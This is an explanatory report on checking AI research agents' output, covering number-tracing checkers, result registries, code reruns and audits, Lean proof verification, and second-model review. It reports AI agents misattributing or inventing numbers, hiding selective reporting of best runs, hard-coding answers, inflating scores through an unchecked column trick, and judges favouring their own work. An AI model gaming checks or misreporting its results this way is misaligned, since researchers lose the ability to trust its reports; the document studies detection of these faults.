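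Searching the agent's files for each reported number, the obvious automated test, also finds misattributed numbers. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. They also changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of those matched a number in the files. An agent's files can contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value appears somewhere.

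This makes the 81% harder to interpret. An invented number would probably match some entry by chance, and the annotators would then have labelled it "wrong source". The 1.57 that matched a timer could be such a case. The baseline's fidelity of 0.9992, reported for the proposed method, is much clearer evidence of misattribution because the two quantities are closely related. Misattribution may well be the more common problem, but its true share could be lower than 81%.

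### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It reads the paper's LaTeX source, the text file from which the PDF is made, and collects numbers that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, except those with only one significant digit, which match too many things. It takes evidence only from files that programs wrote, such as result tables and logs. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number the agent typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

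For each claim, the checker first finds every entry that rounds to the reported value, so a reported 8.04% matches an entry of 0.0804. It sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because summary results rarely come from it.

It then scores how well each entry's label fits the claim. For a number in a sentence, it uses the words in the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption. It compares these with the words in the entry's label and file name:

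score = words in common / (√(different words in total) × √(words around the claim))

Suppose there are 8 relevant words around the claim and 5 in the entry's label, and 3 of them are the same. Together they contain 10 different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.34. The best-matching entry must score at least 0.12.

Finally, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a claim only if the reported value's match scores higher than every decoy's match. Otherwise, the match could be a coincidence.

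Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two claims. One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a particular encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold. The checker did not certify the claim, and the human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

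### What a missing certificate means

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. Its certificates therefore had a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the rules before labelling any claims, and precision was about the same on papers they had set aside for a final test (27 of 29). The annotators were members of the research team but did not see the checker's verdicts while labelling.

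The context score does most of the work in separating correct sources from wrong ones:

| Rule | Claims certified | Of these, traceable | Altered values certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87% |
| Value and context score | 103 | 95 (92%) | 19% |
| Value, context score and decoys | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

Adding the decoys didn't improve precision on the labelled claims and eliminated 17 correct certificates. But it greatly reduced the chance of certifying a value that was wrong by construction, which would matter if an agent made up its numbers.

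Because the checker is this cautious, it would certify only about 23% of a paper's numerical results in ordinary use. Of the 126 labelled results it did not certify, the annotators traced 80, or 63%, so a team that rejected every uncertified number would reject more good numbers than bad ones. Sometimes the right entry scored just below the threshold because the sentence contained several numbers, and sometimes a log line or an entry with a vague label scored higher than the correct one.

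An automated check with 23% coverage would certify about 34 of a paper's 147 numerical claims and leave about 113 for a person to check. At two minutes each, those would take 3.8 hours, compared with 4.9 hours for all 147. On average, two or three of the 34 certified numbers would still be wrong.

The time saved depends on the agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions, it certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. In the labelled samples, the checker was no better at recognising traceable numbers from Sol than from the other agents, so the gap is probably due to how well each agent's papers match their files. The figure for Astra is less certain because the checker finished only four of Astra's 15 submissions.

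The benchmark's AI judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had about two or three criteria on traceable numbers for each submission, so it may have checked a few headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified claims and found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were numbers the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

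### Giving the same evidence to a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. They compared the model with the checker on 129 results they had not used to tune any method. The model accepted 91 of the 94 traceable numbers, while the checker certified 51. Both had a precision of 89%.

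The model and the checker had equal precision, but the model accepted 19 of the study's 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were wrong-source numbers, the kind of error the check was supposed to find.

The two methods make different mistakes, so their combined verdicts are more informative than either alone. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| Checker | Language model | Claims | Traceable |
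|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

When the checker and the model both accepted a number, it was almost always right. The model rejected five numbers that the checker had certified, and it was correct each time. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a person should look at such disagreements first. The large group of numbers that only the model accepted is harder to deal with, because one in five was wrong. This group would make up a larger share of ordinary work, since the sample contained more certified claims than a typical paper does.

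### Restricting numbers while the agent writes

A team can also stop many bad numbers from entering the paper. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that builds a registry of allowed numbers from its experiments. The registry holds the mean, standard deviation and result for each random seed under every experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it, and it receives finished tables that contain only registered values.

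After the agent writes a draft, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the matching condition. If the abstract, experiments or results section contains an unregistered number, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces any unregistered number with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten machine-learning topics with and without these checks, keeping the best of three attempts at each topic. Five papers reached the quality score needed for acceptance without the checks, compared with three with them, so the checks would seem harmful if judged by acceptance rate alone. But a manual audit found that three of the five papers produced without the checks contained values that appeared in no measurement record. It found no invented values in the papers produced with the checks.

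The registry can block a paper for reasons unrelated to dishonesty. In a separate experiment with different levels of human involvement, 11 of 13 failed runs stopped at the drafting stage because the system had no usable results. Causes included datasets that the system could not load and missing software packages. Liu and colleagues think stopping was correct but want the system to state the cause more clearly.

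Matching numbers by condition should prevent an agent from attributing the baseline's result to the proposed method, but it could still miss other misattributions. For instance, a standard deviation reported as a mean might match an entry for the right condition. It is safer for the agent to insert each value directly from a named entry in a result file than to type it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend this and expect it would remove most of the misattribution they found. Later checks would also take less work, because each number would have a record of its source.

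### Real numbers from bad experiments

A number can come from the run that the paper describes and still be worthless. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Every method had zero bias and zero variance, so the experiment failed to distinguish between them. An automatic check detected the identical results, but the run continued. The paper then passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements.

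In another run on the same topic, the system was instructed to confirm that the methods gave different results, using scripted guidance in place of a human expert, and it produced a usable comparison. A program could run this check, but someone has to think of it in advance. The same is true of checks for many other design faults that can produce perfectly traceable numbers, such as a baseline that the agent barely tuned or test data that leaked into training.

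### Selective reporting

An agent can also mislead readers by reporting only its best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' working records showed that they knew they were doing this, but they mentioned it only in passing or not at all in their reports. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the disallowed selection.

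An agent that runs enough tests can get a significant result by chance. If it runs *k* independent tests of methods that make no difference, at the usual threshold of .05, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 64% for 20 tests. If the agent reports only the successful test, the *p*-value will still pass statcheck and the result will still trace to a real run.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* recorded failures on only 5% of its criteria for selective reporting. Selective reporting may have been rare there, but a judge can easily miss a run that the paper under review never mentions.

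Abuah argues that a list of *p*-values doesn't contain the information needed to detect selection. Two clinical trials might report the same *p*-value for a subgroup, even though one team chose patients over 65 before seeing any results and the other chose the patients who had responded to treatment. The second choice makes the result much less convincing, but the difference is visible only in the steps that produced the subgroup.

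TACET, Abuah's extension to Python, records those steps. If an analysis uses outcomes to select data, TACET permanently marks the selection as having examined all of them and no longer lets the analyst present it as a test planned in advance. TACET also sets a limited budget for false positives. Each claim uses up part of the budget and a successful claim restores some of it, so an agent can't keep running tests until one succeeds.

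A drawback of the budget is that the order of the claims can change the verdict. In one of Abuah's examples, a claim with a *p*-value of .014 passes if it follows a successful claim but fails if it comes first. The agent also has to do the whole analysis inside TACET, since the system has no record of tests run elsewhere.

Most teams could start with a simpler check, which is to list the runs that a paper leaves out. A program can do this if the team logs every run in a place where the agent can't edit or delete entries. Many of the omitted runs will be failed starts or debugging runs, so a person still has to decide which omissions matter, but a paper that reports 3 runs when the log contains 40 needs to explain the difference.

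## Rerunning code and machine-checking proofs

Matching a reported number to a result file shows that the number came from some earlier run, but not whether the agent's submitted code would produce it again. A reviewer can test this directly by rerunning the code. In mathematics, proof-checking software allows an even stricter check. Polished prose can't affect the result of either check, but both require the work to be in a form that a computer can execute.

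### The ScientistOne audit

In May 2026, Google researchers published *ScientistOne*, which audits 75 papers by five AI research systems. The audit combines a rerun with three other checks. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data across cloud networks. All the research systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every problem came with an official evaluator, a program that runs a submitted solution and returns a score.

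The auditors first use a language model to extract the score from the paper, then run the submitted code on the official evaluator to see whether the scores match. Next, five AI judges read the code and vote on whether it breaks the task's rules, for example by hard-coding the answers to known test cases. The auditors then look up every reference in bibliographic databases. Finally, language models compare the method section with the code and vote on whether they match. Papers may leave out details, so they fail this check only if they describe a fundamentally different algorithm.

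| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

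The first column covers only four of the five problems, because scores on the fifth depend partly on running time and therefore on the hardware. Overall, 42 of 60 scores matched (70%), and 39 of 75 method sections described the code (52%).

The 18 mismatched scores had different causes. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the writing model had taken the score from a side experiment. One of these papers reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. Two other failures occurred because one of the auditors' settings switched off the solution's tuning step. Some of AutoResearchClaw's solutions crashed because helper files were missing, and others gave scores that varied by 2% to 3% from run to run. A person therefore has to find out why a rerun failed before concluding that the agent misreported anything.

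Reruns can also expose a real measurement that a paper has mislabeled. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had computed this number as an internal measure, so a search of its files might well have found it. The official evaluator couldn't confirm any score because the submitted code crashed.

AutoResearchClaw also did worst on the comparison between method and code. Its writing stage receives information about the experiments but not about how the solution works, so it makes up names and descriptions. One of its papers reported a score only 3% above the average of the reruns. But the paper described a fast approximation of the cost of each schedule, while the code ran the full simulator every time. Comparing only the scores would not have revealed this mismatch.

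The auditors built ScientistOne, the system that scored best. It checks its own drafts for many of the faults the audit looks for, so a good result was likely. The auditors also had to adapt the other four systems to these problems, and they blame most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations on its poor fit with the benchmark. People confirmed every failure on the first three checks, so the other systems' faults there are real. But ScientistOne's lead might be smaller in an independent audit.

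The audit also missed some violations. Three systems independently inflated their scores on a table-arranging task in the same way, by moving values between columns, which the evaluator didn't check. The judges flagged AI-Researcher's paper, but only two of five flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's. ScientistOne's row should therefore show at least one violation. The auditors did not estimate how many other violations they missed.

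### Reading the code and running it

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, which uses a paper's claims to decide which code to read and which experiments to run. ReAgent first turns each claim into a record of the dataset, settings, metric and reported result. It then looks for the code for each claim in the repository (the folder of code and other files behind the paper), starting with the instructions and configuration files. At this stage it can find a method that the code leaves out, or test data that the agent used in training.

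When checking a claim requires running an experiment, ReAgent writes a plan and a second agent carries it out. That agent installs the software, obtains the data and runs the experiment. It may correct a file path but must not change the method. ReAgent labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They had to exclude 92, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the other 96, AI models suggested possible faults and three of the researchers verified them. They found 28 repositories inconsistent with their papers. The most common faults were a method that differed substantially from its description (10 repositories) and leaked test data or labels (7). Only one repository had hard-coded results.

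The published percentages imply the following counts for the code-reading stage:

| Tool | Inconsistent repositories flagged, of 28 | Consistent repositories flagged, of 68 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 30% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |

Static-Audit flagged nearly everything, so its perfect recall is of little use. Shen and colleagues adapted it from a tool that Luo and colleagues built to find other kinds of faults. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent. All three used GPT-5.4, and newer models might do better.

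ReAgent's verdicts at this stage were right for 78% of repositories, but a tool that flagged nothing would have been right for 71%, so its recall of 82% and false-alarm rate of 24% are more informative. At those rates, a team with 100 papers, 5 of them inconsistent, could expect about 4 correct flags and 22 false alarms.

A mismatch between paper and code can be harmless. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu et al., 2026) describes an agent that checks draft papers. If a paper names one training algorithm and a configuration file names another, the agent issues a warning instead of an error, because the file may be out of date.

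The records often don't allow a verdict. Wang and colleagues checked 114 claims from three competing systems that the code matched the design. They confirmed only 2 mismatches but could not verify 86 of the claims. Of 122 such claims from their own system, 1 was a mismatch and 7 were unverifiable. *ScientistOne* found far more mismatches, but it judged whole papers and had no category for unclear cases.

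### Cost, randomness and tolerances

A successful rerun takes little human time, but it can take a lot of computing. Training a model again may take as much computing as it did the first time. PaperDoctor therefore ranks experiments by their importance to the paper's main claims and by whether it can run them. Within each priority level, it evaluates existing models before it trains new ones. A person sees the estimated processor hours, data and storage, and must approve the plan before anything runs.

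Evaluating a saved model takes less compute than retraining it, but it doesn't show whether the agent trained the model as described. If the agent trained it on the test data, the evaluation will reproduce the inflated score.

Other shortcuts can cause false alarms about good results. One AutoSOTA report gave a score of 99.42, which ReAgent reproduced exactly using the official evaluation. Codex ran a simplified version to save compute and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable.

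Missing files cause similar problems. In another repository, ReAgent obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation. It labelled the result "blocked" so the team would know to ask for the file, whereas "mismatched" would have implied that the number was wrong. ReAgent completed the experiments in 73 of the 96 repositories. Its verdict on whether a rerun supported the reported results was right for 87, including some where the rerun did not support them.

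Even a complete rerun may give a slightly different number, because many programs use random values. *ScientistOne* runs each evaluator five times and accepts a relative difference of up to

max(1%, 3σ / |*s̄*|)

where *s̄* is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If five runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a reported score may differ from the average by up to 2.4%.

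Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores follow a bell curve and a paper honestly reports a single typical run, the rule would wrongly reject its score about 5% of the time when the 3σ term sets the tolerance. Twenty runs would reduce this to less than 1% but take four times the computing.

The same tolerance helps an agent that reports its luckiest result. The best of 20 runs is on average about 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean, so it would usually pass. Even without a complete log of the runs, comparing many papers might reveal this selection if the reported scores were nearly always better than the rerun averages.

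Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can make a rerun match exactly, but the match doesn't show whether the result would hold with another seed. PaperDoctor has a language model judge each difference in context, including the variation the paper reports, instead of applying a fixed tolerance. This suits papers with unusual metrics, but a team can't calculate the false-alarm rate in advance as it can for a fixed rule.

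### Errors that a rerun repeats

Rerunning code that contains a mistake usually produces the same wrong result. In Shen and colleagues' benchmark, 33 repositories reproduced their reported results, but 8 of these were inconsistent with their papers. Reruns alone would have missed all 8, but ReAgent's code-reading stage detected 7.

DeepScientist's version of the column trick had the same effect. Its code did score 0.697 on the official evaluator, so the paper passed the score check. The fault was in how the code got that score, which the evaluator did not test.

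Someone who reads the code can still miss a programming error. Rewriting the analysis from the written method, without looking at the original code, would expose some of these errors. But this repeats much of the work, so it makes most sense for the few results that an important decision depends on.

### What Lean verifies

Proofs are easier to check by machine because they don't vary between runs. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

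Machine checking works for proofs that are far too long for people to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Human referees spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

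The kernel can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described one that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export proofs and check them independently, so a team can run an important proof through more than one kernel.

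The code can also contain gaps that the kernel isn't designed to detect. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file may add its own axioms and so assume what it should prove, or it may contain the placeholder "sorry", which lets a proof continue past a missing step. Anyone who checks AI-written code should run the Lean command that lists the axioms behind a theorem.

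Someone first has to compile the code, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked a mathematician to examine its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's machine ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Isolating AI-written code from the rest of the computer is also wise, because the code could delete files.

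### Whether the formal statement says what the paper says

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It cannot check whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper, because the paper is written in ordinary language.

The Xena Project gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version makes the same claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, although no valid proof of it can exist.

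That mistake would soon become obvious, because every attempted proof would fail. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a definition is accidentally so strict that no object satisfies it. Any claim about all such objects is then automatically true, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that is irrelevant to the original problem.

An expert can usually compare the statements quickly, but some depend on many definitions. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in October 2026, draws on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Reading them at one minute per line would take about 93 hours. As of November, Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions. The author considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement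 is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the code solves the problem, the Lean check doesn't cover the argument in the paper.

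Announcements can also overstate what a theorem proves. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the released Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Lean can't settle this dispute because the disagreement is about what the prize problem requires.

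### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Xena Project estimates that around 45% include some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 42% of the main results have a formal version.

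OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project. Fully formalizing the proofs in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the invalid step.

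The withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three stem from one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a manuscript chosen at random would more likely than not be one of those. The way Lean works is a stronger reason to trust a formalised result.

A paper can have Lean code without having a formal proof of its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena Project found that around 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. If the same 13% applies to the manuscripts, about 39% of the 722 have code that states their main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically confirmed that these statements were faithful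 and that the code compiled, although Xena Project had no reason to expect failures.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the papers without a formal check. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell says OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

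Formal proofs may not take long to produce. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own results. A team that uses agents for mathematics could therefore ask for Lean code with every proof and spend its own time checking the statements.

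### Fields with and without such checks

| Kind of work | What a machine can repeat | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the paper |
| Software and chip design | A proof that the design meets its specification | Whether the specification is right |
| Computational experiments | The whole experiment, if code and data are available | Whether the experiment was a fair test |
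| Laboratory and field studies | The data analysis | Whether the measurements are sound |
| Literature reviews and policy analyses | Individual calculations | Whether the argument holds |

Formal proof has spread beyond mathematics to fields where people can specify exactly what a correct result must do. De Moura describes how an AI model translated a widely used compression library into Lean and proved that the code works for every possible input, which no set of tests could show. Engineers use formal verification on chip designs, and researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

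*ScientistOne*'s checks worked well partly because each problem had an official evaluator. Biology and materials science would need different checks for laboratory procedures and simulations, and *ScientistOne*'s auditors have not built those checks. If an agent analyses data from a laboratory, a team can rerun the analysis in minutes, but it has to repeat the experiment to check the measurements. A literature review has no experiment to repeat, so a person or another agent has to read it to test its overall argument.

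## Checking one agent's work with another

A second agent can read a whole paper and look for any kind of fault, including weak arguments and unfair comparisons that no database lookup or rerun would reveal. A review takes a minute to half an hour and usually costs a few cents to a few dollars. How many errors the reviewer finds depends on its model, instructions and tools, and on how much it has in common with the agent that did the work.

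### Ways to arrange the review

The simplest check is to ask the agent to review its own work before the session ends. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives reasons to expect this review to be lenient. A model's first answer influences its later judgements, models tend to agree rather than challenge, and their accuracy falls as the conversation gets longer. In a fresh session, the same model sees only the finished output, so no earlier answer in the conversation influences its review. A team can also use a different model, preferably from another company, because it will have been trained differently. Or it can pool several reviews and follow up every error that any reviewer reports.

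Models judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether the fixes were correct. They overrated their own wrong fixes, and allowing them more reasoning did not reliably help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations that they and other models had written. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges ranked them.

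The bias seems weaker when the question has a checkable answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist verified corrections to their own drafts, and found little or no sign that they do. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether a review had identified a particular planted error. None of the judges favoured reviews by its own company's models. Asking a reviewer for specific errors, with evidence for each, is therefore safer than asking for an overall score.

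### Why independence matters

Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer finds 60% of what the first one missed, and together they find 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still find only 60%, and the second review adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each reviewer has recall *r* and the correlation between their detections is φ, the share that at least one of them finds is

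1 − (1 − *r*)² − φ*r*(1 − *r*)

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between six review setups on the same astrophysics papers. If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors and their correlation is in that range, together they would find between 71% and 79%.

Different tools may help as much as different models. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, downloads cited papers and reads them, while Claude Code wrote short programs to check calculations. These were two of the best setups, and they had a correlation of only 0.04 on citation errors and on numerical errors. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so the test cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the models.

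A second agent can make the same mistakes as the first even if it runs on another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it also tended to accept the mistakes it would have made itself.

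Kim and colleagues' results come from models that are now old and from exam questions, and answering those is quite unlike reviewing a research paper. But if the pattern holds, checking work with a second company's model will add less as all the models improve.

Adding more reviewers has the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The formula for claims that come from the same paper also applies to these models and gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the nine models were worth roughly two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where even a unanimous vote would have misled the team.

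### Same-model and cross-model review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the arrangements directly in 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The same-session reviewer in the table had already seen the original request, while the others received only the finished work.

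| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Same model, same session, second look | 23% | 21% |
| Same model, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

A fresh session without the request made little difference. On a measure that combines both columns, only the second look differed significantly from it. The second look did worse partly because its prompt told the model to focus on what it hadn't raised before.

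Two same-model reviews in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one same-model review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the strongest single reviewer, rather than because the two models were different. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

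Results also varied a lot between runs. The same-model reviewer found 56 errors in the run used for the main comparison, but only 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%, so the mixed pairs' advantage doesn't depend on which runs are compared.

A more serious problem is that no raw output survives from the 360 same-model sessions, only files into which an agent copied the results. In one batch of 30, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that the batch's records were unedited reviews and excluded it, along with 14 failed sessions by other models. The remaining same-model records may be sound, but nobody can check them without the raw output.

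Other flaws could have favoured the mixed pair. All the work was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, and the scoring program relied partly on Korean keywords. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was, so it may have seen the answer key. None of its reports mentioned the key, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The scoring program could also credit a review for naming the right line even if the review described a different problem, and Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

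The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing a capable reviewer than for choosing a different model from the one that did the work. The best choice may also depend on the type of work. Every cross-model setup scored higher than every same-model setup on the tutorials, while the same model in a fresh session did best on code. Song did not test these differences for significance, but the tutorial result may be more relevant here because research reports are more like tutorials than code.

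### How many errors AI reviewers find

Several studies have planted errors in real research papers. Litvak tested eleven systems on ten altered psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested their strongest models on 24 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. *To Err Is Human* tested its GPT-5 checker on altered copies of five AI papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and tested two older models that anyone can download.

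| Study | Errors planted | Best single reviewer | All reviewers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | 93% (11 systems) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | In 24 papers | 72% | 83% (6 models) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | Not reported |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | 60% | One system only |
| Alharbi | 145 | 25% | Not reported |

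The best systems found a much larger share of errors than the BMJ's human reviewers, who found about 30% of the major errors planted for them. The comparison is rough because the errors and the task differed. None of these studies tested the newest models, so current systems may do better.

Pooling the findings of different systems helped in both studies that measured it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 12 percentage points more than the best single model. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times. The repeat runs added nothing, but pooling all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93.

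The seven errors that no system found are strong evidence of shared blind spots. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about 1 in 6,500. All seven errors were omissions. For example, one paper had lost its preregistration details and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission. A team can't expect more reviewers of the same kind to fix this. It would do better to give the reviewer a list of items that every paper must contain, and to compare the paper with the log of all the runs.

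Planted errors might also be unusually easy for AI reviewers to notice, because AI models helped create most of them. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors.

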